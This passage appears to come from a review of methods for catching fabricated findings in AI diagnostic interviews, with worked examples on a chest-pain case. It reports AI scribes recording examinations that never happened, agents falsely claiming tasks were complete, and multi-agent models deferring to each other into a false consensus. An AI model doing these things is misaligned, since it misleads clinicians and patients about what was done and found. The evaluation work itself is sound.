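The best version was 22.3% more accurate than the basic one, also in relative terms. In the main results on exam questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 42.2% to 50.2%, a gain of eight percentage points. It scored 45.6% when it answered immediately and 55.8% with the full case, so asking questions recovered a little under half of the difference. Llama-3-70B recovered much less, scoring 58.5% immediately, 60.9% with the best version and 84.7% with the full case.

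MEDIQ-Expert has no step that would catch a fabricated finding. The model writes its initial assessment once, and it stays in the conversation for every later turn. If the model invents a swollen calf in its assessment of the patient with chest pain, it can draw on that finding in all its later confidence ratings and questions.

With a confidence threshold, an invented finding may end the interview sooner. Suppose a system gives a diagnosis once its probability reaches 60%. With an accurate record, no disease in the chest-pain example is above 40% after the opening message, so the system asks a question. The invented swelling raises pulmonary embolism to 67%, so the system gives that wrong diagnosis without asking anything.

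### Reviewing a diagnosis before submitting it

Feng and colleagues built a stricter control, EVD-Harness, for MedEVM, their benchmark in which findings arrive one at a time and a diagnosis cannot be changed once submitted. The software surrounds an unchanged language model, controls what the model sees, and submits a diagnosis only after a review.

The system needs a reference work, the Contrastive Diagnostic Wiki, which a language model compiles in advance from published case reports. The researchers excluded reports connected with the test cases. From each report, the model extracts the final diagnosis, the competing diagnoses, the features they share, and the findings used to tell them apart. The wiki has pages on diseases and tests, and "bridges" between them that explain how to distinguish diseases that look alike.

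During a case, the harness repeats the same steps for every new finding:

1. It adds the finding to a numbered record and retrieves the relevant wiki pages.
2. The model reads the whole record, the wiki pages, the candidate diagnoses and its own last two actions. It either waits or proposes a diagnosis.
3. If it proposes one, a separate call to the same model reviews the proposal. This reviewer, called the evidence witness, explains which findings favour the diagnosis over its rivals and whether any missing information could change the choice. It accepts the proposal or tells the system to wait, and it cites evidence by giving an entry number and a passage copied from that entry.
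4. A program checks that each passage appears word for word in the entry. If the witness accepted the diagnosis but a citation fails, the model gets one chance to correct the citations.
5. The harness submits the diagnosis or waits for the next finding.

Let $S_t$ be 1 if the witness accepts the diagnosis at turn $t$, explains the distinguishing evidence and sees no gap that matters, and 0 otherwise. Let $Q_t$ be the set of citations and $P_t$ the set of all passages in the record so far, each paired with its entry number. The harness submits the diagnosis if $V_t = 1$, where

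$$V_t = S_t \cdot \mathbf{1}[\varnothing \neq Q_t \subseteq P_t].$$

The second factor is 1 only if the witness gives at least one citation and every citation matches the record.

Accuracy rose for all five models that Feng and colleagues tested. The gains ranged from 12.0 percentage points for Qwen3-32B (50.9% to 62.9%) to 51.1 points for Claude Opus 4.8 (34.2% to 85.3%). The share of diagnoses given too early fell from a range of 11.3–50.2% to 10.9–20.4%.

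Claude's large gain came from giving a diagnosis more often, not from better checking. Without the harness, it gave no diagnosis in 59.8% of cases, each of which counted as an error. With the harness, it gave none in 8.4%. The next table compares results with different parts of the harness on 200 cases. "Format only" means that the model used the harness's reply format and saw only its last two actions, but had neither the wiki nor the witness.

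| Correct diagnoses (%) | Model alone | Format only | Format and witness | Format and wiki | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.5 | 75.0 | 77.5 | 77.5 | 86.5 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 61.5 | 60.0 | 66.0 | 74.0 | 78.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 59.5 | 57.5 | 63.0 | 72.0 | 75.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45.5 | 43.0 | 54.0 | 65.0 | 68.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.0 | 46.5 | 50.5 | 58.5 | 63.0 |

For Claude, the new format and the shorter history account for 37.5 of the 49 points gained. The other four models did slightly worse with the format alone, so their gains came from the wiki and the witness. On their own, the wiki added 12 to 22 points for these models and the witness added 4 to 11. Random wiki pages added only one point, so the content of the pages matters.

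Since the wiki supplies medical knowledge, much of the improvement probably comes from interpreting true findings better. That is useful, but it corrects errors of medical knowledge rather than fabricated findings. The size of each gain depends heavily on the baseline run. Kimi-K2.6 working alone diagnosed too early in 17.0% of cases in Feng and colleagues' first experiments, but in 49.6% in the comparison with the harness.

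### What the citation check can catch

The harness also made models less likely to accept planted evidence. Before the corrective findings arrived, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the planted diagnosis in 66.4% of cases on its own and in 15.5% with the harness. The wiki and the witness likely led the model to wait until later findings had ruled out the planted diagnosis, but the tests with parts of the harness removed can't confirm this because they didn't include planted evidence. The citation check can't explain the drop, because a planted finding is part of the record and a quotation from it matches exactly.

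The check works better on findings that the model invents. If the model cites "calf swelling" as evidence for embolism and the patient never mentioned it, the program finds no matching passage and rejects the citation.

This works only if the text in the record comes from outside the model. MedEVM meets this condition because the benchmark supplies every entry. In many interview systems, a language model summarises the patient's answers. If it invented a swelling, the swelling would become a numbered entry that the witness could quote exactly.

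The check also can't show whether the cited passage was the real reason for the diagnosis. A model might rank embolism first because of the invented swelling but cite the patient's genuine breathlessness. A model allowed to repair a failed citation could likewise replace the invented finding with a true one that supports the diagnosis only weakly. The witness is meant to detect weak support, but it is the same language model and may make the same mistake.

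### What the review costs

Each proposed diagnosis needs at least one more model call, and a repair needs another. A model that proposes a diagnosis after every new finding could trigger many reviews in one case. Feng and colleagues give no figures for the extra computation or delay.

The witness can also reject too many proposed diagnoses. On the 200 cases, adding it to the wiki raised the share of cases without a diagnosis for every model, by as much as 7.5 points for Claude. When the researchers gave models complete exam-style cases, the harness was 2.2 to 7.8 points more accurate without the witness. Those cases had no further information to gather, so every rejected proposal became a wrong answer.

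In MedEVM, the system receives findings without asking for them. In an interview, it would have to turn the witness's remarks about missing information into a question for the patient. Feng and colleagues leave active questioning to future work.

### Requiring eight fields before a diagnosis

*Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination* (Srivastava, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) combines a checklist for the interview with a test of whether repeated diagnoses agree. The checklist is OLDCARTS, a memory aid doctors use to describe a symptom by its onset, location, duration, character, aggravating or alleviating factors, radiation (whether pain spreads), timing and severity.

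One model, called the triage nurse, questions the patient and labels each question with the field it concerns. A program keeps a variable $V_i$ for each field, which starts at 0 and changes to 1 when it finds the label. The interview can move on to diagnosis when

$$\sum_{i=1}^{8} V_i = 8 .$$

If the triage nurse tries to finish while fields are still missing, the program sends back a list of them. The interview ends after 15 turns even if some fields are still missing, which is why the full system averaged only 6.7 completed fields.

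The program marks a field as complete when the triage nurse asks the question, before the patient replies, so "I don't know" counts as much as a clear answer. In the paper's example of a message the program must be able to read, the model writes "The pain is sharp" and then asks the patient to describe the pain. If the patient hadn't already called it sharp, that statement would be a fabricated finding, and the program would still mark the character of the pain as complete.

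Marking the field only after the reply arrives would be an improvement, as long as "unknown" is a valid entry. Otherwise, a model that can't get an answer might make one up, as the nursing software did when it filled in a normal temperature.

The fields also cover only part of a medical history. In the chest-pain example, all eight fields could describe the pain without the system asking about fever.

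### Measuring disagreement among five diagnoses

After the interview, the system generates five differentials from the same conversation and measures how much they disagree, using a form of semantic entropy. The usual version, which *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025) describes, groups answers with the same meaning, such as "It's Paris" and "Paris, I think", and calculates the entropy of the groups. Srivastava and colleagues group two diagnoses, such as "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", if another language model judges, with a probability of at least 0.7, that each implies the other.

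If there are $m$ groups and $p_j$ is the share of all the listed diagnoses that fall in group $j$, the score is

$$H = \frac{p_1\log_2\frac{1}{p_1} + \dots + p_m\log_2\frac{1}{p_m}}{\log_2 m} .$$

Dividing by $\log_2 m$ keeps the score between 0 and 1. With a single group, the division is undefined, so the score is 0 by convention. A score above 0.5 flags the case as uncertain for another model, the safety supervisor, which reviews the diagnosis and can send it back up to three times.

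Suppose that four of the five samples name only embolism and the last names only pneumonia. The shares are 0.8 and 0.2, so

$$H = \frac{0.8\log_2\frac{1}{0.8} + 0.2\log_2\frac{1}{0.2}}{\log_2 2} = 0.72 .$$

Four samples out of five agree, but the case is already well above the threshold. The problem is worse when the samples contain lists of diagnoses.

| Contents of the five samples | Groups | $H$ |
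|---|---|---|
| All name only embolism | 1 | 0 |
| Four name only embolism, one names only pneumonia | 2 | 0.72 |
| All list embolism and ten other diseases appear once each, two per sample | 11 | 0.91 |
| All list embolism, pneumonia and chest-wall pain | 3 | 1 |

Five identical lists of three diseases get the highest possible score, higher than five lists that share only embolism. The formula pools all the listed diagnoses, so it treats a differential with several items as disagreement, even when every sample lists the same ones.

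That could explain why the average score in the evaluation was 0.93. Since no case can score above 1, at most about 14% of cases could have scored 0.5 or less. The flag therefore applied to at least 86% of cases and did little to help a reviewer find the risky ones.

### Where the accuracy gain came from

Srivastava and colleagues tested the system with Llama-3.1-70B on 150 cases adapted from medical exam questions.

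| | Average fields marked | Samples | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No required fields | 2.4 | 1 | 38.0 |
| Required fields | 6.4 | 1 | 32.7 |
| Required fields and five samples | 6.7 | 5 | 49.3 |

The required fields alone lowered accuracy by 5.3 points, or eight cases, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the longer history didn't help a system that produced only one diagnosis. Unanswerable questions may also be a reason. They lowered accuracy in the MEDIQ results, and an exam case may not include whether a pain spreads or what makes it worse.

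The rise to 49.3% doesn't show that measuring disagreement improved the diagnoses, because the full system had five chances to list the right disease and the others had one. The researchers counted a case as correct if the disease appeared anywhere in the combined lists from the five samples. If each sample independently had a 32.7% chance of listing it, at least one of the five would do so in $1 - 0.673^5$, or 86%, of cases. The actual figure is much lower because the samples largely repeated each other, but a little variation would be enough to add 17 points.

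The entropy score can't have caused the improvement in this test because the researchers left out the safety supervisor, the only part of the system that acts on the score. A fair comparison would give the version without required fields five samples too, or score only the single final diagnosis the patient would receive.

### Why samples can agree on a wrong diagnosis

A better entropy formula would still miss many errors caused by a fabricated finding. Let $R$ be the true findings in the conversation and $f$ the invented calf swelling. All five samples come from the model's version of

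$$P(d \mid R, f),$$

and none from $P(d \mid R)$. Comparing them shows how uncertain the model is after accepting the swelling. It gives no information about whether the swelling is real.

In the chest-pain example, pneumonia and chest-wall pain are tied at 40% with the accurate record. If each of the five samples named one of the two at random, they would disagree 94% of the time, and the system would flag the uncertainty. The invented swelling puts embolism far ahead at 67%. If each sample then names the most probable disease, all five name embolism, the entropy is zero, and the system does not flag any uncertainty.

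The closest direct evidence comes from general knowledge questions. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, had four Qwen3 models write long factual answers and checked their claims on the web. Semantic entropy was 28 to 34% lower for fabrications that immediately followed another one than for the fabrication that started the run. In the largest model, it fell from 0.255 to 0.167. The later fabrications were also nearly four times as common, so semantic entropy was weakest at flagging errors where most of them occurred. These were small models, and the errors followed each other within a single answer, but a diagnosis based on an invented symptom similarly follows from an earlier fabrication.

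Repeated samples can agree on an error even without an earlier fabrication. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), a small Llama model answered questions about short texts, ten times per question. For about 12% of its hallucinations, all ten answers were identical. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls these self-consistent errors and uses a stricter definition, in which 15 random samples and the model's most probable answer must all be wrong and mean the same thing.

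Sampling would be more useful when the model records the findings. The system could summarise the opening message five times, without showing the model any earlier summary, and compare the results. If the model writes "calf swollen" 30% of the time and "calf not swollen" the rest of the time, the summaries would contradict each other in 83% of such tests. The method would work less well for very common findings. If the model fills in a normal temperature 97% of the time, all five summaries would contain it in 86% of cases.

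### Asking more, waiting longer or confirming

Further questions help with a fabricated finding only indirectly, by adding true findings that outweigh it. They rarely test the finding itself, because many systems prevent the model from asking about anything already in the record. In one of Saley and colleagues' prompts, the model must ask at least five questions and may ask up to 60, but it may not repeat an answered question, even in different words.

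*A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) applies a similar rule in code. At each turn, the program asks about the symptom with the highest expected information gain, excluding those already in the patient's query or covered by earlier answers. It stops when one diagnosis has a probability above 0.95, when no remaining symptom would be informative, or after five questions. If the record contained an invented symptom, the program would never ask about it.

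This program also rules out every diagnosis that conflicts with an answer. If the system misrecorded the answer, the correct diagnosis would drop to zero probability, and no later answer could bring it back. In a system that only adjusts the probabilities, true findings can still reverse the error.

Delaying a diagnosis helps even less by itself, because nothing changes until a new finding arrives. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) presents Safe-Psych, a benchmark of psychiatric cases in which information arrives in stages. Without instructions to hold back, models made the vast majority of their diagnoses before experts considered the evidence sufficient. Prompts that encouraged abstention made early diagnoses much less common and well-timed ones more common, but the models also missed many diagnoses altogether.

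Of these controls, only confirming a recorded finding with the patient can remove a fabrication. The next table compares the options for the patient with pneumonia, using the probabilities from the earlier example. In each case, the record contains the invented swelling at the start, and the patient answers truthfully.

| Probability (%) | Embolism | Pneumonia | Chest-wall pain |
|---|---|---|---|
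| Diagnose now, or wait without asking | 67 | 17 | 17 |
| Ask about immobility ("no") | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Ask about immobility ("no") and fever ("yes") | 19 | 76 | 5 |
| Confirm the calf swelling ("no") | 14 | 43 | 43 |
| Confirm the calf swelling ("no") and ask about fever ("yes") | 5 | 89 | 6 |

After the correction, the best next question is also about fever again, with an expected gain of 0.44 bits, compared with 0.16 for immobility. But a system that selects questions by expected gain never rechecks an entry it treats as certain, so developers have to make confirming such entries a fixed step.

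Some systems already ask the patient to check a summary of the history. The version of AMIE that Brodeur and colleagues tested gives its summary in the third of five phases, while it is still refining the differential, so a correction can still change which questions it asks. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes g-AMIE, a version that takes the history but leaves the diagnosis to a physician. It asks the patient to confirm its summary in the last phase, after the questions meant to separate the candidate diagnoses. In *DiagLink* (2026), patients can likewise amend the summary only after they have answered all the questions.

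Asking the patient to confirm findings late in the conversation can correct the record, but the system may already have used turns on the wrong disease. Patients can also confirm only the findings they see. In g-AMIE, a separate model writes the physician's note from the transcript after the conversation, so the patient would never get to check a finding that this model invents. Vedadi and colleagues compared the whole system with clinicians in 60 simulated consultations, and their results don't show how many errors the confirmation step removed.

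The wording of the question probably matters too. "You mentioned that your calf is swollen" is more leading than "Have you noticed any change in your legs?" Asking patients to confirm findings does little to catch symptoms they made up. Most patients also cannot correct an invented blood result, so the system would have to check it against the laboratory's report.

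## Checking claims against the conversation and medical sources

A system can check many doubtful findings against the conversation or the medical record instead of asking the patient about them. It has to check claims about medicine against a guideline, a paper or a textbook. Passing one of these checks doesn't show whether a claim would pass the other.

Suppose the system's summary for the patient with chest pain again lists a swollen calf, which she never mentioned, and concludes that she probably has a pulmonary embolism. A checking program retrieves a guideline that lists leg swelling among the signs of a clot. The guideline is correct and the reasoning is consistent with it, but the program hasn't checked whether the patient reported any swelling. The added citation may even do harm by making the diagnosis look better supported.

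*VeriSim* (2026), a framework for testing medical AI with simulated patients, checks claims against the patient's history as well as medical sources. In one example, a simulated patient mentions taking a diabetes pill every morning. The program searches and finds metformin, a common diabetes drug, so the statement makes medical sense. But the search results also show whether each drug is in this patient's history, and none of them is. The program rejects the statement and sends the patient model the real medication list.

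### A list of findings with their sources

The same step would work for a diagnostic interview if the system stored a source beside every finding. After two turns, the list for the chest-pain case might look like this:

| Finding | Status | Source | Patient's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp pain on breathing in | present | patient, turn 1 | "it stabs when I breathe in" |
| Breathlessness | present | patient, turn 1 | "I'm short of breath" |
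| Cough | present | patient, turn 2 | "I've got a cough" |
| Recent immobility | absent | patient, turn 2 | "on my feet all week" |
| Calf swelling | present | none | none |
| Fever | not asked | none | none |

A simple program can reject the fifth row because it has no source. Deleting the row removes the eightfold increase in the odds of embolism that came from the swelling, but it doesn't establish that the calf is normal. The swelling becomes missing information, like the fever, so the system has a reason to ask about it again.

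*ELICITED* (2026), a benchmark of simulated consultations based on health records, keeps a list of this kind. The list links each accepted fact to an entry in the patient's record and shows who first mentioned the fact and in which round.

The sources must come from outside the model, as in EVD-Harness's citation check. *TumorBoard* (2026), in which several models discuss patients with brain tumours, has a rule that rejects any claim used as its own evidence. By contrast, Wang and colleagues instruct the model that updates their stored record to add only facts confirmed in the patient's current message. This instruction is sensible, but it relies on the same model that might invent the finding to follow it.

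*DeepLens Diagnosis Agent* (Bayeshi, Kocaman and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a program to check quoted evidence. A small medical model first turns the case into a table of facts. It later compares the candidate diagnoses using quotations from that table, and the program deletes any line of evidence whose quotation doesn't match an entry. The whole system correctly diagnosed 60.14% of 915 difficult cases, compared with 23.99% for the same model alone. The researchers, who work for the company that sells the model, didn't test the quotation check separately from the system's other additions, which include a medical literature search and a library of diagnostic hints.

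The check also can't catch an error in the table itself. In the researchers' worked example, the final answer gives "Weight loss due to impaired intake from oral lesions" as a verbatim quotation, but the case description actually reports a 5-kg weight loss "attributed to impaired intake due to oral lesions". The paraphrase is harmless, but an invented finding could enter the table the same way.

### What happens when systems check the source

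Fatehi, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions*, tested a system that checks medical notes against the conversations they came from. One model writes a note from a dialogue between a doctor and a patient. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, splits the note into single claims, compares each with the transcript, and rates the severity of any unsupported claim. The first model then rewrites only the sections that need changes.

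On 250 synthetic dialogues, a small model's first drafts contained 26 critical hallucinations. Up to two rounds of rewriting reduced the number to 13, and up to four reduced it to 6. GPT-4.1 had one left after up to two rounds. The judge that chose what to rewrite also counted the remaining errors, so the totals leave out any it missed. It also found critical hallucinations in 9 of the 250 reference notes, so either those notes contain errors or the judge was wrong.

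Invented negatives can pass this check. The researchers treat unsupported "pertinent negatives" (statements that a relevant symptom is absent) as a normal convention of medical notes and exclude them from the factual score used to decide whether to accept a note. An invented "no fever" could therefore pass in a note on the chest-pain interview.

*VERGE* (2026) extracts symptoms of colorectal cancer from clinical notes. Before it accepts that a symptom is absent, it searches the note for evidence that the symptom is present. This catches a "no" that the note contradicts, but it can't catch an unsupported "no" about a symptom the note doesn't mention. *VeriDx* (2026), which checks a proposed diagnosis against the requirements for that disease, handles this case better by marking unobserved information as missing instead of negative.

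A cited source can also be genuine but belong to a different patient or examination. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of systems that investigate patient records, accepts a claim only if the cited evidence concerns the right patient, hospital visit and time. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a CT scan showed an unexpected pulmonary embolism and nobody had told the treating doctors. An X-ray report from the day before recorded fluid around the lung, which someone had reported by telephone. The model GLM-5.3 tried to list the fluid and the telephone call under the CT scan, but a fixed rule blocked the entry because the cited report belonged to another examination.

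Eminovic and colleagues tested six models on 91 versions of simulated radiology tasks, with three levels of protection. With only basic permissions, 19.4% of the runs contained a serious error. Adding eleven fixed rules, such as a check that the cited source exists and is current, lowered this to 16.7%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Adding a model that compared each entry with the available documents lowered it to 13.2%. The errors included omissions and false claims that a task was complete, so these aren't rates of fabricated findings.

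In 43 of the 91 versions, the researchers planted a misleading statement in one document, such as a transfer letter that put a collapsed lung on the wrong side. When models made errors in these versions, 58% of the erroneous statements cited the altered document. A source check would find real text behind such a statement, because the error was in the source. The check can help a person investigate a false finding by showing who supplied it, but it can't show that a finding is true.

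### Findings that come from another patient

Retrieval can create false findings as well as expose them. Some systems look up similar past cases and add them to the prompt, which puts other patients' details in the model's input. *When Retrieval Hurts* (Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 chest X-rays. LLaVA-1.5, an older general-purpose model, wrote a report on each X-ray, first from the image alone and then with the reports of the three most similar images added.

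The retrieved reports doubled the model's score for identifying the correct findings, from 0.201 to 0.402. They also raised the share of the model's reports with at least one unsupported finding from 32% to 80%. In 76% of cases, an unsupported finding also appeared in the retrieved reports. Coincidence can't explain most of that overlap, because only 18% of cases had such a match when the researchers compared reports written without retrieval with the same retrieved texts.

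The model often copied whole phrases, including details of devices and operations. In 95% of its reports, at least eight consecutive words came from another patient's report and didn't appear in the correct one. This was partly because the search matched images mainly by anatomy and how they were taken. For 24 of 28 X-rays with no labelled disease, it retrieved at least one report of an abnormality.

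Retrieving only the closest matches wouldn't have solved this, because harmful and harmless results had almost the same similarity scores. A newer model might copy less, and this one missed most of the true findings in every condition. Still, a diagnostic system that retrieves old embolism cases could record another patient's swollen calf as the current patient's. Retrieving a guideline is safer in this respect because it contains no other patient's history.

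### Checking claims about medicine

A genuine quotation from a guideline may support only part of a claim. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes, telling them to attach an exact quotation from a guideline to every medical claim. Claude Opus 5 did so for 98.0% of its claims, but a model judge found that the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. The best model, GPT-5-mini, reached 78.3%. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for more suitable passages, the supported share for Claude Opus 5 rose to 85.1%, so the guidelines supported many claims that its chosen quotations did not.

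Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, examined what happens when a system also tries to correct the errors it finds. They wrote 160 questions based on four European guidelines, 100 of them about realistic patients. The system answers each question in five steps:

1. GPT-5.4 writes an answer from memory.
2. GPT-4.1-mini splits the answer into single claims and labels each as a guideline fact or a statement about the patient.
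3. A search finds five guideline passages for each guideline fact.
4. GPT-4.1-mini uses the passages to mark the claim as supported, refuted or unverifiable.
5. GPT-5.4 rewrites the refuted claims, and the system checks the new answer, for up to three rounds.

In step 4, the system automatically marks statements about the patient as unverifiable, and only refuted claims go on to step 5. An invented finding such as calf swelling would therefore never reach step 5. This is reasonable for a guideline checker, but it means the results cover errors of medical knowledge, mostly wrong thresholds or recommendations that were too strong or too weak.

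The researchers ran every question three times with each of four search methods, which gave 1,920 final answers. They then manually reviewed all 606 refutations from the first round of checking. Only 284 (47%) concerned true hallucinations. The verifier had also refuted 235 claims that agreed with the guideline and 87 that agreed with another medical source or another edition of the guideline. Many refutations were repeats because the four search methods checked the same initial answers, and the 284 hallucination refutations came from 59 distinct mistakes.

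Among the claims in the final answers that the verifier still refuted, 49 were genuine errors. They appeared in 32 answers, or 1.7% of the total. Masimov and colleagues describe the improvement as roughly tenfold, but that compares 284 claims with 32 answers. Comparing claims with claims gives a reduction of about sixfold, from 284 to 49.

The 1.7% also leaves out wrong claims that the verifier accepted. To estimate how many there were, a physician reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts and found five that were wrong. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, or about 452 of 14,274. That is more than the 284 that the verifier caught. The uncertainty range is 95 to 963 claims, and even the lower end suggests that more than 32 answers contained an error.

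### What a wrong refutation costs

A checker's objections are often wrong, partly because most claims are true. Suppose 4% of claims are false, and a checker catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the true ones. For every 1,000 claims, it flags 36 false ones and 48 true ones, so most of its objections are wrong even though it judges most claims correctly. In the radiology study, 64 to 68% of the blocked actions would have caused no error.

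The harm from a mistaken objection depends on what the system does next. Eminovic and colleagues let the model revise a blocked action up to twice, and unnecessary blocks did not detectably reduce the share of tasks completed correctly. In the cardiology study, the system was told to change any claim the verifier refuted. The next table shows what happened to 134 distinct claims, grouped by whether the verifier was right to object.

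| Outcome | Claim was false | Claim was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in the final answer | 38 | 18 |
| Weakened | 8 | 17 |
| Rewritten into an error | 4 | 15 |
| Kept despite the refutation | 1 | 12 |
| Still refuted at the end | 6 | 8 |
| Different outcomes in different runs | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 59 | 75 |

The system made one in five correct claims wrong by trying to fix them. Rewriting introduced 17 of the 49 genuine errors in the final answers, or 35%. A model told to fix a correct statement has to change something, and the loop ends when the verifier stops flagging errors, even if the answer is wrong.

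A checker that compares findings with a transcript could do similar damage. Suppose the patient with pneumonia truthfully reports a fever, which raises the probability of pneumonia to 86%. If the checker overlooks her message and deletes the fever, the probability drops back to 40%. If the model wrongly changes the entry to "no fever", the probability falls to 13%. Deletion is safer because the system can ask about the empty field again, unless it has a rule against repeating questions. Keeping the entry, marking it as disputed, and rechecking the original message would be safer still.

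### Comparing a revision with the original

Med-HEAL, the project in which Liao and colleagues collected BioMistral's errors on hospital discharge summaries, includes a correction method with a safeguard against harmful changes. A model first answers a question about a patient's discharge summaries, then checks its answer for the most important error. It keeps the answer if it finds no error. Otherwise, the system searches the documented errors for a patient with a similar discharge summary. It then gives the model the identified error and a correct answer from the similar case, and prompts it for a new answer based strictly on the current patient's record.

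Finally, the model checks the revised answer in the same way. If the revision appears to contain more errors than the original, the system keeps the original. Otherwise, it uses the revision. The cardiology system had no such comparison and rewrote 15 correct claims into errors. Comparing the two answers might have preserved some of those claims.

Liao and colleagues tested five small models on 962 questions.

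| Correct answers (%) | First answer | After Med-HEAL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 48.1 | 50.4 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 76.9 | 85.9 | 9.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.6 | 92.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.1 | 94.1 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.3 | 98.0 | 1.7 |

The gains were statistically significant for DeepSeek, Qwen2.5 and Llama. The researchers corrected the table's figures for errors by the model judge, based on 100 answers that people had also reviewed. This correction makes every difference 25% larger, so DeepSeek's uncorrected gain was about 7.2 points. BioMistral often couldn't follow the instruction to criticise its own answer, and long discharge summaries left little room in its input for the extra text.

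Showing the models similar cases without the self-criticism gave little or no benefit and sometimes lowered accuracy. The researchers didn't report a test of self-criticism without a retrieved case, so it isn't clear whether the documented errors contribute anything. The benefit may come simply from the model rereading the discharge summary alongside its own answer.

The rule for rejecting a revision depends on the model's own judgment, and a model that wrongly found fault with a correct answer may well choose its revision. The method could remove an invented calf swelling if the model compared its answer with the record, but not if it only checked whether the answer was medically plausible. The study measured overall accuracy, so it doesn't show how many invented findings the method removed.

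### Review by several models

Some developers assign models different roles, such as radiologist and surgeon, and have them discuss the case and agree on an answer. In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied 14,400 runs of six such systems. The cases came from six sets of medical questions, three of which included images. Another model checked each discussion at fixed points for ten types of failure.

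At least one model stated something unsupported by the text or image in 16.63% of cases overall, and in 36.14% of cases in the radiology set VQA-RAD. These errors usually appeared when a model first read the case and often remained in later rounds. In one case, a model chose the right answer about a pathology image but mistook the specimen's label for a surgical clamp and the picture for a view of an operation. The other models built on that description, and the whole group settled on a wrong answer.

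Zhu and colleagues call this false consensus, meaning that the models agree without having checked the evidence separately. In 98.42% of cases, at least one model repeated its initial view during the discussion instead of looking at the source again. In 28.76%, the final step favoured an answer because of the role of the model that gave it. One group answering a question about a pelvic CT followed the "radiologist" over two other specialists and got it wrong. In 5.11%, a correct minority view lost to a wrong majority.

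The auditing model probably overstates some of these rates. In a check of 400 judgements against those of medical experts, it missed six failures but reported 48 that the experts rejected. It was least accurate on unsupported observations and failures to use specialist knowledge. The systems didn't reliably improve accuracy, and many did worse than a single model when that model was strong.

Whether a second model adds evidence depends on how likely it is to agree with a mistake. A useful measure is the ratio

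$$\frac{P(\text{second model agrees} \mid \text{first is right})}{P(\text{second model agrees} \mid \text{first is wrong})} .$$

Agreement from the second model multiplies the odds that the first model is right by this ratio. If the second model receives only the first model's summary, it will accept the calf swelling whether or not the patient mentioned it. The ratio is then about 1, so agreement adds nothing, even from ten such reviewers.

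In the cardiology study, Masimov and colleagues gave a second verifier, GPT-5.4, the same claims and passages. It confirmed 234 of the 284 correct refutations (82%) and 149 of the other 322 (46%), so the ratio for the two verifiers is 1.8. Acting only when both verifiers objected would have raised the share of correct refutations from 47% to 61%, but would have missed 50 true hallucinations.

The stronger model brought a modest gain. The two verifiers agreed on 74.2% of the 906 decisions they both made, with a kappa of 0.505, conventionally considered moderate. They also tended to make the same mistakes. The second verifier refuted 113 of the 235 correct claims that the first had wrongly refuted, but disputed only 11 of 300 claims that the first had accepted. This may be partly because some claims are hard to judge. The two models also had the same instructions and the same five passages,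 so an inaccurate passage could have misled both. A second verifier that ran its own search would be more independent.

Of the accepted claims, the physician found that three of the 11 disputed by the second judge were wrong (27.3%), compared with two of the 89 undisputed ones (2.2%). These numbers are small, but someone with limited time should probably start with the claims on which the models disagree.

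In the chest-pain case, the second model should therefore receive the original conversation and list its own findings before it sees the first model's list. A program can then compare the two lists. If only one contains calf swelling, the system checks the patient's messages. If both contain it, the system still needs a supporting passage, because models trained on similar medical notes can invent the same likely finding.

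Once the swelling has entered a group discussion, further debate is a poor way to correct the error. Zhu and colleagues recommend checking the source again or restarting the process with corrected facts. Neither step exposes a symptom that the patient made up. Detecting that would take a second source, such as a physical examination or a test result.

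## Clinicians and patients as the last check

In the worked example, the model's summary lists calf swelling that the patient with chest pain doesn't have. A doctor who examines the patient will see that both calves are normal, which lowers the probability of pulmonary embolism from 67% to 14%. If the doctor reads only the summary, they can't make this correction, and they may still put embolism first even if they reason well from the listed findings.

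The patient knows her calf is normal. But if the system tells her only that she may have a blood clot in her lung, she can't know that the diagnosis depends on a swollen calf, so she has no reason to object.

AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note, make errors that a reader may catch only by knowing what happened in the consultation. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of three commercial scribes, describes a note that recorded disturbed sleep although nobody had mentioned it. Another note recorded a heart tracing as done when the doctor was still trying to arrange one. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, add that two of the three scribes documented physical examinations in notes on telephone consultations. The doctor who made the call knows that no examination took place, but a colleague who reads the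 record a month later may believe that one did.

Someone who wasn't present can still check an AI summary against the full record. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, one AI summary of a simulated patient's record gave worsening diabetes as the reason for a higher drug dose. A clinician checked the record and found that the dose had increased because the patient tolerated the drug. Nobody had yet repeated the blood test that would show whether the diabetes was worse.

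Reviewers also miss many errors. Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

### Physicians who receive wrong advice

Most trials with physicians have tested wrong advice in general, such as an incorrect diagnosis. The physicians usually had the true case, so they could check the advice against it. A physician who receives the invented calf swelling as part of the case has nothing to check it against, so these trials may understate the harm from a fabricated finding.

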